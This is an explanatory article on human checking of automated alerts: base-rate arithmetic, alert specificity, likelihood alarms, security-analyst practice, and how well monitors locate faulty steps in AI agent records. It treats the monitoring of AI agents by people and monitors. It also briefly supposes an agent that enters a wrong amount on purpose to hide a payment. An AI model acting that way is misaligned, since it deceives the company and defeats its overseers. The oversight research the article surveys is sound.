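# Human Verification of Automated Alerts and the Role of Alert Specificity

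## Monitors, inspectors and the arithmetic of a two-stage check

In human verification of automated alerts, an automated system, the monitor, screens every record or signal in a stream and raises an alert (or flag) when it detects a possible fault. A person, the inspector, then examines the flagged cases and decides which alerts are correct. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) gives automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms as examples. Hospitals, computer security teams and companies that run AI agents now use the same arrangement.

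Two-stage checks are usually used because there is too much data for a person to review. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The installation's logs would grow by about a million audit records a day, including traces of one or two attempted break-ins. The officer could not read them all, so a program would scan the records and the officer would read the ones it flagged.

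### Verification, compliance and unaided inspection

Verification means deciding whether an alert is correct by looking at evidence other than the alert itself, as when a security officer traces a suspicious login in the log. Compliance means acting on an alert as if it were correct, with or without verifying it. An officer who locks the account as soon as the alert appears is complying without verifying.

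Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, write that an operator can comply with an alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it against other information before deciding. Only cross-checking is verification, and it isn't always possible. Their examples of alarms with nothing to check against are a remote smoke detector and a cockpit icing alert. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, also counts compliance and cross-checking separately. A cross-check there might mean looking at a photo or video feed, or going to see in person. The distinction matters because a study that records only whether people acted on an alarm can't show whether they checked it first.

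In unaided inspection, a person examines cases that no monitor has picked out, like a quality inspector who opens every tenth box on a line. A person who inspects alerts has a particular claim to test and sees only cases the monitor has selected, and both differences affect the numbers.

### The monitor's numbers

Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 records, of which 100 are faulty. The base rate, the share of records that are faulty, is 0.1%.

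The monitor flags 90 of the 100 faulty records, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound records, a false alarm rate of 1%. The inspector therefore receives 1,089 flags, of which 90 are correct. The share of flags that are correct, called the predictive value, is 8.3%.

When sound records outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, a monitor that flags 90% of faulty records and only 1% of sound ones is wrong in about eleven of every twelve alerts. This is because 1% of the sound records is still about eleven times as many records as 90% of the faulty ones.

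Different fields have different names for these quantities. Psychologists who study alarms usually call sensitivity the "hit rate". Axelsson uses two easily confused terms, "detection rate" for sensitivity and "Bayesian detection rate" for predictive value.

The word "specificity" has two unrelated meanings here. In statistics, it is the share of sound cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false alarm rate. The monitor in the example has a statistical specificity of 99%. Alert specificity is how much information an alert gives about what is wrong, where, and on what evidence. A monitor with a statistical specificity of 99% might output only a record number and the word "suspect", while another might give the exact line and the rule it breaks but be wrong half the time. From here on, "alert specificity" always refers to the content of the alert, and "false alarm rate"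 replaces the statistical term.

A monitor's sensitivity alone tells us very little about how good it is. Without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a monitor could detect every error by rejecting everything, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes. Axelsson illustrates the same point in a footnote with someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown, and so identifies every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

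### The inspector's numbers and the product rule

The inspector now reviews the 1,089 flags. If the inspector confirms 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the confirmations will include 72 real faults and about 50 sound records. Of all confirmations, 59% are correct, compared with 8.3% of the original flags. However, the inspector wrongly rejects 18 correct flags, and another 10 faults never reach the inspector because the monitor didn't flag them.

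The general rule is a pair of products:

- sensitivity of the pair = monitor's sensitivity × inspector's confirmation rate on correct flags (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72)
- false alarm rate of the pair = monitor's false alarm rate × inspector's confirmation rate on false flags (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005)

A fault counts as found only if the monitor flags it and the inspector confirms it, and a sound record becomes a false alarm in the same way. Adding an inspector can therefore lower the detection and false-alarm rates but never raise them. The benefit depends on how much more often the inspector confirms flags on real faults than flags on sound records. If the inspector confirms every flag, the pair performs exactly like the monitor alone. An inspector who confirmed half the flags at random would pass on about 45 real faults and 500 false alarms, and the predictive value would still be 8.3%.

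The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a record is faulty are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, the monitor's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate. The inspector's confirmation multiplies them by another 16 (80% divided by 5%). The resulting odds are 1,440 to 999, which equal the 59% probability found earlier. The coin-tossing inspector's confirmation multiplies the odds by 1, so it leaves them unchanged.

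*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) applies the same rule to a simulated security team. Together, the monitors detect 98.4% of attacks and raise alerts on 14.3% of benign activity. The analyst confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. When the analyst reviews every alert, the detection rate falls to 88.5% (0.984 × 0.90) and the false alarm rate falls to 0.7% (0.143 × 0.05). At the paper's base rate of 2%, that would raise the share of correct alerts from about 12% to about 72%.

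They conclude from this that reviewing every alert is not the best policy for detection. When the analyst reviews only 12% of alerts, detection stays at 97.1%, but the false alarm rate also stays high, at 12.6%. They acknowledge that this result depends on their assumption that the system acts automatically on every unreviewed alert and that the action always works. The values are illustrative, chosen for a simulation, but real teams face the same trade-off, in which an imperfect inspector reduces false alarms but loses some detections.

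### Why the inspector's rates must come from flagged cases

The product rule is exact, but only if the inspector's two rates are the rates on flagged cases. Using rates measured in ordinary unaided work instead assumes that the monitor and the inspector make mistakes independently. Often they won't, because both look at the same kind of record and the same things may cause errors in both.

Suppose an inspector working alone would find 80 of the 100 faults and wrongly condemn 5% of the sound records, and judges each record the same whether or not it is flagged. If the monitor's 10 misses are all among the 20 faults the inspector would also miss, the pair finds 80. If none of the misses overlap, the pair finds 70. Multiplying the two detection rates gives 72, which is off by at most 8 faults.

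The monitor falsely flags 999 of the 99,900 sound records, and the inspector, working alone, would condemn about 5,000. The overlap could be anything from none to all 999. Multiplying the two false-alarm rates predicts an overlap of 50 records. If the sound records that the monitor flags also tend to look odd to a person, which seems likely, the true number could be several hundred, and most of the improvement from 8.3% to 59% would disappear.

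People may also judge differently when they know they are looking at flagged records. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, explain that an observer's willingness to say "yes" depends on how often there is something to find, so "yes" answers should become less frequent as the chance of a signal falls from 50% to 10%. In the running example, one record in 1,000 has a fault in the full stream, compared with one in 12 in the flagged pile. An inspector moving from the stream to the pile would probably become readier to confirm, which would raise the confirmation rates for both real faults and false alarms. The alert itself may also sway the verdict. A later section covers this effect and the measured accuracy of inspectors.

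Sorkin and Woods built this dependence into their analysis. They treated the monitor and the human as one detection system whose two parts observe partly correlated noisy channels. They used signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer can distinguish signal from noise separately from how ready the observer is to say "signal". Pollack and Madans had studied such pairs in 1964, but Sorkin and Woods worked out the analysis in detail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, also treats the overseer's monitoring as a signal detection task.

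### What happens when faults become rarer

Now let the base rate fall tenfold, so that only 10 of the 100,000 records are faulty, and leave everything else alone.

| | 100 faults in 100,000 | 10 faults in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 999 | 1,000 |
| Predictive value of a flag | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Real faults confirmed | 72 | 7.2 |
| False flags confirmed | 50 | 50 |
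| Share of confirmations that are correct | 59% | 13% |
| Correct flags wrongly rejected | 18 | 1.8 |
| Faults never flagged | 10 | 1 |
| Flags read per real fault confirmed | 15 | 140 |

The monitor and the inspector are as good as before, and together they still find 72% of faults. But the inspector now reads 140 flags for each real fault confirmed, and most of the confirmations are wrong. This optimistically assumes that the inspector's rates stay fixed, but a person who sees one real fault in 112 flags may well start dismissing them all.

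Predictive value therefore depends on the setting as well as the monitor. The worked example in Schuler's dissertation has a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, both much worse than those of the monitor above. Its alerts are correct 57% of the time because 40 of the 100 cases it screens contain a real signal. With 100 faults in 100,000 records, the same monitor's alerts would be correct about 0.2% of the time. Manzey and colleagues varied the base rate in their experiments to produce alarms with predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9. As Schuler points out, experimenters usually make faults far more common than they are in the world, so an inspector can't expect a high predictive value from a laboratory to hold at work.

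Axelsson brought the base-rate problem to intrusion detection. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 of the day's million audit records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, however, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be true.

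Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Likewise, in the running example, raising the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the predictive value from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lifts it to 47%. When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close. He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, and those detectors are now a quarter of a century old, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare things.

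### What review cannot recover

An inspector cannot raise the pair's sensitivity above the monitor's, because the inspector opens only the records that the monitor flags. In the first example, the pair would find 90 faults even with a perfect inspector and would miss the other 10, which are among the 98,911 records that nobody opens.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI system that flags possible errors in cases from SNAP, the US food assistance programme, for staff to check before the state pays. The system flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check, so if they check every flag they correct 64% of the detectable errors. Other errors leave no trace in the case file. If an applicant never mentioned a job, for example, the documents contain nothing for the AI to compare, so the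 error is never flagged and remains uncorrected.

One remedy is to check some unflagged cases too. In one of Chohlas-Wood's arrangements, staff who have finished the flagged cases move on to unflagged ones, starting with those a statistical model rates most likely to contain an error. When faults are rare, a search without this kind of guide is very unlikely to succeed. In the running example, an inspector who drew 1,000 unflagged records at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no faults.

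The alternative is to make the monitor flag more. Suppose a lower threshold raises its sensitivity from 90% to 98% and its false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The number of flags then rises from 1,089 to 5,093. An inspector with unchanged rates would confirm 78 real faults instead of 72, and 250 false ones instead of 50, and would have to check more than 600 extra flags for each extra real fault confirmed.

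Whether that is worthwhile depends as much on the inspector as on the monitor. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates on its own, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and inspector together. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) infer from that analysis that a human with a monitor may do better than a human alone only when the monitor's false alarm rate is relatively low. Yet in their own experiments with student pilots, an alert biased towards false alarms led to better accuracy than one that made as many misses as false alarms. The base rate probably explains part of this. About half of the aircraft in those experiments were on a real conflict course, so even the alert biased towards false alarms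 was right 72% of the time.

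## What an alert can say: degrees of alert specificity

Two monitors with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate can leave an inspector with very different amounts of work. An inspector given only a record number has to search for a fault, while one given the suspect entry and the document that contradicts it only has to compare the two.

### From a bare signal to a repeatable demonstration

Suppose an AI agent enters supplier invoices in a company's accounts. The record of one night's work has 400 steps, and at step 212 the agent typed in $1,480 for an invoice of $4,180. A monitor that suspects the mistake could raise any of these alerts:

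| Level | Alert |
|---|---|
| Bare signal | "Alert: record 5071." |
| Graded likelihood | "Record 5071: high risk (70%)." |
| Category of fault | "Record 5071 contains a data-entry error." |
| Location | "Record 5071, step 212: data-entry error." |
| Evidence with a reason | "Step 212 enters $1,480 for invoice 883. The invoice reads 'Total due: $4,180'. Two digits appear to have changed places." |
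| Repeatable demonstration | "Run the attached script, which adds up the invoices and compares the sum with the ledger. The ledger is $2,700 short." |

An inspector who receives only a bare signal knows that the monitor has reacted to something, but not to what. If the alert includes a demonstration, as security researchers' reports of software flaws often do, the inspector can reproduce the fault without trusting the monitor.

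Real alerts mix these levels. A monitor can attach a likelihood to a named step. Locations also vary in precision. When several AI agents share a task, the monitor may name the agent at fault or the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as the coarser target, because one agent may act many times in a record and a monitor can name the right agent but the wrong step.

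A more detailed alert can also be wrong in more ways. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to read failed agent records and name the responsible agent, the step and the type of error. On records with planted faults, it found the right step 90.9% of the time but got all three details right only 77.5% of the time. An alert can therefore be right that there is a fault and still mislead the inspector about what it is.

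### One horn for two warnings

An inspector who receives a bare signal must work out what kind of fault it refers to, and may get this wrong. On 14 August 2005, Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737, took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressure control still in manual mode after a maintenance check. The cabin did not pressurise properly, and at about 12,000 feet a horn sounded to warn of this. On that aircraft, the same horn also warned pilots on the ground that they had not set the aircraft up correctly for take-off.

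Greek accident investigators concluded that the crew mistook the horn for the take-off warning. The pilots kept climbing, and within minutes lack of oxygen had incapacitated them both. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel, then crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

The horn was a correct alert. Its meaning could be deduced, since the take-off warning works only on the ground, but the two pilots had to do this while running short of oxygen. A signal with two meanings can also lead people to reject a correct alert. A pilot who checks the flaps and finds them in order has good reason to dismiss a take-off warning, but has learned nothing about the cabin pressure. The US aviation regulator later ordered separate lights for the two warnings on older 737s, which in effect added a category to the bare signal.

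### Graded likelihoods

A monitor usually has some measure of how strong its evidence is, but an alarm that is only on or off doesn't convey that measure. To fix this, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. These have two or more thresholds, so weak evidence might turn on an amber light and strong evidence a red one.

Psychologists tested the idea with 60 people who ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while also dealing with alerts about faulty containers. Half of them saw a red light for every suspect container. The other half received the same number of alerts, split into red and amber. For this group, 16 of every 100 containers set off a red light, which was right 88% of the time, and another 52 set off an amber light, which was right much less often.

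When participants could not check alerts, the single-alarm group acted on about two thirds of them. The graded-alarm group acted on 99% of red lights and 31% of amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions. When participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container, the single-alarm group checked 92% of alerts, while the graded-alarm group checked 92% of amber lights but only 37% of red ones. Both groups then made about equally few wrong decisions, but the graded-alarm group completed more chemical orders, probably because they spent less time checking. The picture was quick to read and showed conclusively whether the alert was correct, which evidence at work seldom does.

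More grades don't necessarily help. A later experiment on the same simulated plant again had 60 participants, but they had no way to check the alerts. One group had a single alarm that was right 43% of the time. Another had three grades of alert that were right 88%, 50% and 18% of the time, and ten of the 14 people analysed in that group ignored nearly all alerts of the lowest grade. A stricter single alarm, which was right 69% of the time, produced the best results. The monitor missed more faults at that setting, but participants acted on almost every alarm, so together they and the monitor missed the fewest faults.

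A likelihood therefore helps an inspector decide which alerts to check first and which to skip if time is short. It doesn't help with the check itself, because it gives the inspector nothing specific to look for. A single case can't refute it either. If amber lights are right 29% of the time, about seven in ten should be false, so one sound container behind an amber light doesn't contradict that figure. An inspector can test a likelihood only by counting how many alerts of that grade were correct over a long run.

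### What it takes to reject an alert

An inspector can confirm the claim "something in this record is wrong" by finding one faulty step, and can then stop reading. Rejecting the claim requires reading the whole record, because any unread step could be faulty. In the running example, about eleven of every twelve alerts would require a full read.

The alert "Step 212 is wrong" takes much less work to reject than an alert that names no step or type of error. The inspector reads step 212 and whatever it relies on, such as the invoice. But rejecting the alert clears only that step and leaves the other 399 unchecked. "The record contains a data-entry error" falls in between. The inspector can reject it by reading every data entry, which rules out data-entry errors but no other kind.

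The scope of a rejection is the part of the record that it clears if the rejection is sound. A more specific alert takes less effort to reject, but rejecting it clears less of the record.

This causes trouble when a workplace treats rejecting an alert as clearing the whole record. Suppose the monitor flags step 212, but the agent's mistake was at step 180. The inspector reads step 212, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and closes the case. For the record as a whole, this is a wrongful rejection, because the monitor had flagged a record that did contain a fault. In the calculations below, an alert counts as correct if the record contains a fault, even if the alert points to the wrong step.

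### Reading five steps or four hundred

At 15 seconds a step, reading a full 400-step record takes 100 minutes. If the alert lists five steps, reading only those takes 75 seconds.

If the named steps include the fault in only 70% of correct alerts, an inspector who reads only those steps will miss the fault in the other 30%, however carefully they read, because it is in a step they never open. The monitor's own misses limit detection in the same way, one stage earlier.

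A full read can also find faults outside the five named steps, but people who read 400 steps overlook things. If a full read finds 60% of faults, it does worse than a perfect check of the named steps, which finds 70%. An inspector who checks only the named steps and recognises a fault 86% of the time when looking straight at it would match the full read (0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60). Below that rate, the full read finds more.

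A third policy is to read the named steps first and read the other steps only if the named ones look sound. The table applies all three policies to the 1,089 flags of the running example, of which 90 are correct. It assumes that the inspector always recognises a fault in a named step, and that a full read finds 60% of faults whether or not the alert pointed to the right place.

| | Named steps only | Whole record | Named steps, then the rest if they look sound |
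|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 23 hours | 1,815 hours | about 1,710 hours |
| Real faults found, out of 90 | 63 | 54 | 79 |

The third policy finds the most faults but saves only about 6% of the time that full reads take. Nearly all the flags are false, and the named steps in a false flag look sound, so the inspector reads almost every record to the end. Naming a location saves a lot of time only if inspectors may close a case after reading the named steps, but that practice loses the 30%.

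Longer reads also produce more false confirmations. If an inspector wrongly judges one sound step in 1,000 to be faulty, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 0.5% when reading the five named steps and 33% when reading all 400. Across the 999 false flags, inspectors would make about 5 false confirmations if they read only the named steps and about 330 if they read every step.

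### How accurately monitors locate faults in agent records

The 70% in this example is an assumption, and a generous one for AI agents. Research on the question started with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions that needed web searches and file reading. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

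The marking took the experts 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first answers and had to settle those by discussion, so even the standard used to measure monitors is somewhat uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the records to GPT-4o and tested three ways of having it find the mistake. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole record at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

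Those results are old for this field, and later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that follows the dependencies between steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 longer failures, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake. Using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of these failures, and their own new method found it in 24.1%. Duan and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model. It learns from marked failures which words and text fragments tend to distinguish the faulty step from the others in its record.

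| Records | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams (at most 10 steps) | Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o step by step | 15–26% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o step by step | 7–9% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | *FALAT* | 46.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | *FALAT* | 29.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 24.1% |
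| TraceElephant, natural failures | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| CatchBench, natural failures | Duan and colleagues | 37.5% |
| Who&When Pro, planted faults | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The high score of 90.9% comes from planted faults in short records. Who&When Pro has about six candidate steps per record, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, so a random guess is right 31% of the time in the first and 9% in the second. The program also seems to learn patterns specific to the systems it trains on. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems left out of its training, it found the exact step in 49.0% of all records, while always naming the last step would have scored 49.4%. A developer who tested a monitor only on planted faults could badly overestimate how well it will direct inspectors.

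An inspector doesn't need an alert to name the exact step if it names one nearby. On the hand-built team's records, *FALAT* names a step within five steps of the mistake up to 53.4% of the time. An inspector who read the five steps on either side of the named one would spend under three minutes per alert but would still miss nearly half the faults.

A monitor can also list several candidate steps. In CatchBench, the top three choices of the program by Duan and colleagues include the faulty step 77.8% of the time. Three random picks would include it 35% of the time, because these records average only about nine steps.

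*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) proposes a more principled way to choose how many steps to name. The method uses a set of marked failures to find the shortest list that contains the decisive step at a chosen rate. If the rate is 90%, an inspector who reads only the listed steps should miss about 10% of faults because the list omits the decisive step, provided that new records resemble the marked ones. The inspector knows this miss rate in advance, but the list may be long for hard records.

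These accuracy figures understate, in one respect, how useful the alerts are for verification. An early mistake often reappears in later steps, as when one agent repeats another's false claim. These tests give no credit to a monitor that points to the repetition, and an engineer who relied on it would repair the wrong part of the system. But an inspector who only has to decide whether the record is faulty could confirm the alert as well from the repetition as from the original mistake.

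In another respect they are too optimistic, because every record in the tests had already failed. A monitor in actual use must also decide whether there is a fault to locate.

Stronger language models may well do better than those tested here, although *FALAT* reports that larger models alone did not reliably solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in that comparison, found 38.8% of the faulty steps in the automatically built teams' records and 18.9% in the hand-built team's. At rates like these, an inspector who reads only the named step would miss most real faults. The full read, which finds 60%, would be far better.

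### Risk scores and named errors

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food assistance compares two levels of alert specificity. The first, a risk score, ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a payment error but doesn't show where the error is. Staff check chosen parts of the riskiest cases, such as earned income or housing costs. The second, an AI flag, points to a specific discrepancy and shows the information needed to check it.

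Federal law will require states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start at or above that threshold. Review by risk score alone brings 25 of them below it, AI flags alone bring 19, and a combination of the two brings 26. In jurisdictions where risk scores alone and the combination both succeed, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination at the median.

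Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a flag takes 5 minutes to check, that 80% of flags are correct, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. An hour spent on flags then corrects about 7.7 errors, while an hour of searching would correct errors in only three parts of cases, even if every part searched contained errors. Nobody has measured the 80% correction rate or shown that a language model can produce flags of this quality.

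The time assumption may also favour the flags. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation. But when he varied the review times, correction rates and other assumptions one at a time, the combination remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions that reached the threshold with both methods.

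The scope of rejection also affects the combined approach, in which staff who have dealt with the flags in a case don't search the rest of it. This is one reason the District of Columbia stays above the threshold. It needs to remove about 57% of its payment errors by value, and the combination removes 55%. Chohlas-Wood also simulated having staff search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, but this generally left more errors uncorrected for the same amount of staff time.

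### What security analysts ask of an alarm

Computer security teams have long dealt with alarms that lack evidence or a reason. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false.

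The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are "benign triggers", where the tool detected exactly what it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that has decided to keep using them. To reject such an alarm, the analyst needs to know about the company, and more detail about the Java version will not help.

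For other alarms, the quoted evidence would be enough to judge them. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. An analyst who sees the matching text can dismiss the alarm in seconds. But many commercial tools give only a one-sentence description and keep the rule behind the alarm secret. Analysts then have to inspect the network traffic themselves, which may be impossible if it is encrypted. One said that without the content that set off the alarm, "you're pretty blind".

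From the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties that an alarm should have:

- Reliable: it targets a specific malicious activity, relies on signs that don't keep changing, and improves with analysts' feedback.
- Explainable: analysts can understand why it fired without being experts in AI.
- Analytical: it supports the questions that analysts ask when they investigate.
- Contextual: it takes account of the network and the business. An absence of traffic on a Friday, for instance, may only mean that the customer is in Dubai.
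- Transferable: the organisation can adapt it to its own systems.

Only some of the five properties concern what the alarm contains. Reliability is mostly about the false alarm rate, and transferability is about how the organisation sets up the tool. The study had few participants, who were not a random sample and came mainly from security companies in the UK. Alahmadi and colleagues did not test whether alarms with the five properties lead to better verdicts. Finding out would require trials of more detailed alerts.

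In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) tried to explain the alerts of an existing intrusion detector that gives no reasons for them. The detector learns what normally happens on a computer, scores each event by how unexpected it is, and groups suspicious events into 15-minute windows. In their test case, the attack lasted from 11:00 to 12:15, and an alert covering that long a period leaves the analyst with a lot to read. Their software picks out the events that contributed most to the alert. It might show, for example, that a web server started a command shell, which is rare in normal data. They have not yet finished the screen that would show these events to analysts.

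An analyst could verify that claim quickly by checking whether the server started a shell and whether an administrator had a reason for it. But the software works out its explanation after the detector has raised the alert, and several explanations may fit equally well. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that, with standard methods, slightly different starting values could make the software pick out different events, so they added a method that averages over many possible explanations. An analyst who finds an innocent reason for the shell has therefore checked only one explanation of the alert, and another event in the same period may still be part of an attack.

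## What makes an alert possible to check

The verifiability of an alert is the degree to which an inspector with given access, skill and time can establish whether it is correct. An analyst who learns that a web server started a command shell can examine the server and ask its administrator about it, while a teacher who learns that an essay is "87% AI-written" has nothing comparable to examine. Verifiability depends on the inspector and the workplace as well as the alert, so the same alert may be easy to check in one office and impossible in another.

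### Four conditions

An inspector can verify an alert when four conditions hold:

1. The inspector can reach evidence other than the alert.
2. That evidence distinguishes a fault from its innocent explanations.
3. The inspector has the skill to read the evidence.
4. The check costs less than it is worth.

For example, a monitor might flag that an AI agent entered $1,480 for an invoice of $4,180. The alert meets the first condition if the inspector can open the invoice. An inspector who reads only a quotation from the invoice in the alert is trusting the monitor to have copied it correctly.

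The invoice alone might not show whether there is a fault. If the company had returned some of the goods, it might really owe only $1,480, and the invoice would look the same. Evidence that is equally likely with and without a fault doesn't change the odds of a fault, so the inspector would also need to look for a credit note.

Almost anyone can compare two amounts of money, but other evidence takes training to read, and even training isn't always enough. For example, AI systems in breast screening correctly flag some cancers that radiologists cannot see.

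Whether an alert meets the fourth condition can be calculated. Suppose that missing a real fault costs $1,200 and acting on a false alert costs $50. In the running example, where 8.3% of alerts are correct, ignoring every alert would cost an average of $99 per alert and acting on every alert would cost $46, so a check can save at most $46 per alert. If 99% of alerts were correct, acting on all of them would cost only 50 cents per alert, and hardly any check would be worthwhile. But if acting on a false alert cost $10,000, for example because it ruined someone's career, a check would be worth up to $100 even at 99%.

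### Specific but uncheckable, vague but checkable

A more specific alert isn't always easier to check. The alert "At step 212 the agent entered the wrong amount on purpose, to hide a payment" gives a location, a type of fault and a motive. The inspector can check the amount, but if the log records only actions, it won't show whether the agent meant to enter the wrong one.

A shop manager can check even a very vague alert. If a light above the till means only "something is wrong here", the manager can count the cash and compare it with the day's receipts. Likewise, in the simulated chemical plant described earlier, a bare red light was easy to check because a picture of the container showed whether anything was wrong.

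### A score with nothing behind it

Some monitors give a score and nothing else. The argument that nobody can verify such an alert from the score alone has two premises.

A check adds information only if the inspector has evidence beyond the alert. Suppose two alerts both read "97%", and one is correct and the other false. An inspector who sees nothing else has no basis for treating them differently. Over many such pairs, the inspector will confirm correct and false alerts equally often, so a confirmation is no more informative than a coin toss.

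The second premise is that a bare score supplies no such evidence, because it only summarizes what the monitor found. An inspector who confirms only alerts scored above 90% might do better than one who confirms them all, but the developer could have put the same threshold in the software.

An inspector who has only the score can judge the alert only by the monitor's track record, which is how often alerts with that score have turned out to be correct.

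If a monitor's alerts are right 99% of the time but give an inspector nothing to check, the inspector can't tell which alerts are false. Of 1,000 alerts, 990 are correct and 10 are false, so confirming all of them produces 10 errors. Rejecting 50 at random would, on average, remove 49.5 correct alerts and only 0.5 false ones. The inspector does best by confirming every alert, which is no more accurate than using the monitor alone.

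Relying on such a monitor can still be sensible. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 99.999% of the time advising a person who is right 60% of the time. They argue that an unsure person should follow the AI's advice, and that this is the right policy even if the advice later proves wrong. But they point out that someone who relies only on past performance can never do better than the AI.

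A track record can also go out of date. If the monitor's accuracy fell from 99% to 80%, the next 1,000 alerts would look the same to the inspector as earlier ones. Someone would need independent evidence to discover the change.

Inspectors usually know something about the context. A teacher has read the student's earlier essays, and a security analyst knows that the company still uses an old version of Java. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to go wrong there. These cases don't contradict the argument, because these people have evidence beyond the alert. That evidence must still meet the second condition. For example, a sudden improvement in a student's prose could come from a chatbot or from a good tutor.

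An inspector can also investigate further by asking the student for drafts or reading all 400 steps of an agent's record. This is real verification if the evidence exists. But the score only identifies which case to inspect, so the inspector still has to do nearly all the work of an unaided inspection. When most alerts are false, the fourth condition may well not be met.

### When explanations help

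Many developers try to solve this problem by adding an explanation to the score. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

In the main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't disprove it, because there may be another way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

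The same kind of explanation can let a person verify an AI's answer to one question but not another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which might end by calling the film terrible.

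Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 explanations mostly showed which features had influenced the AI. In 21 of those cases, the pair did not beat both the person and the AI alone. In the other three it did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results.

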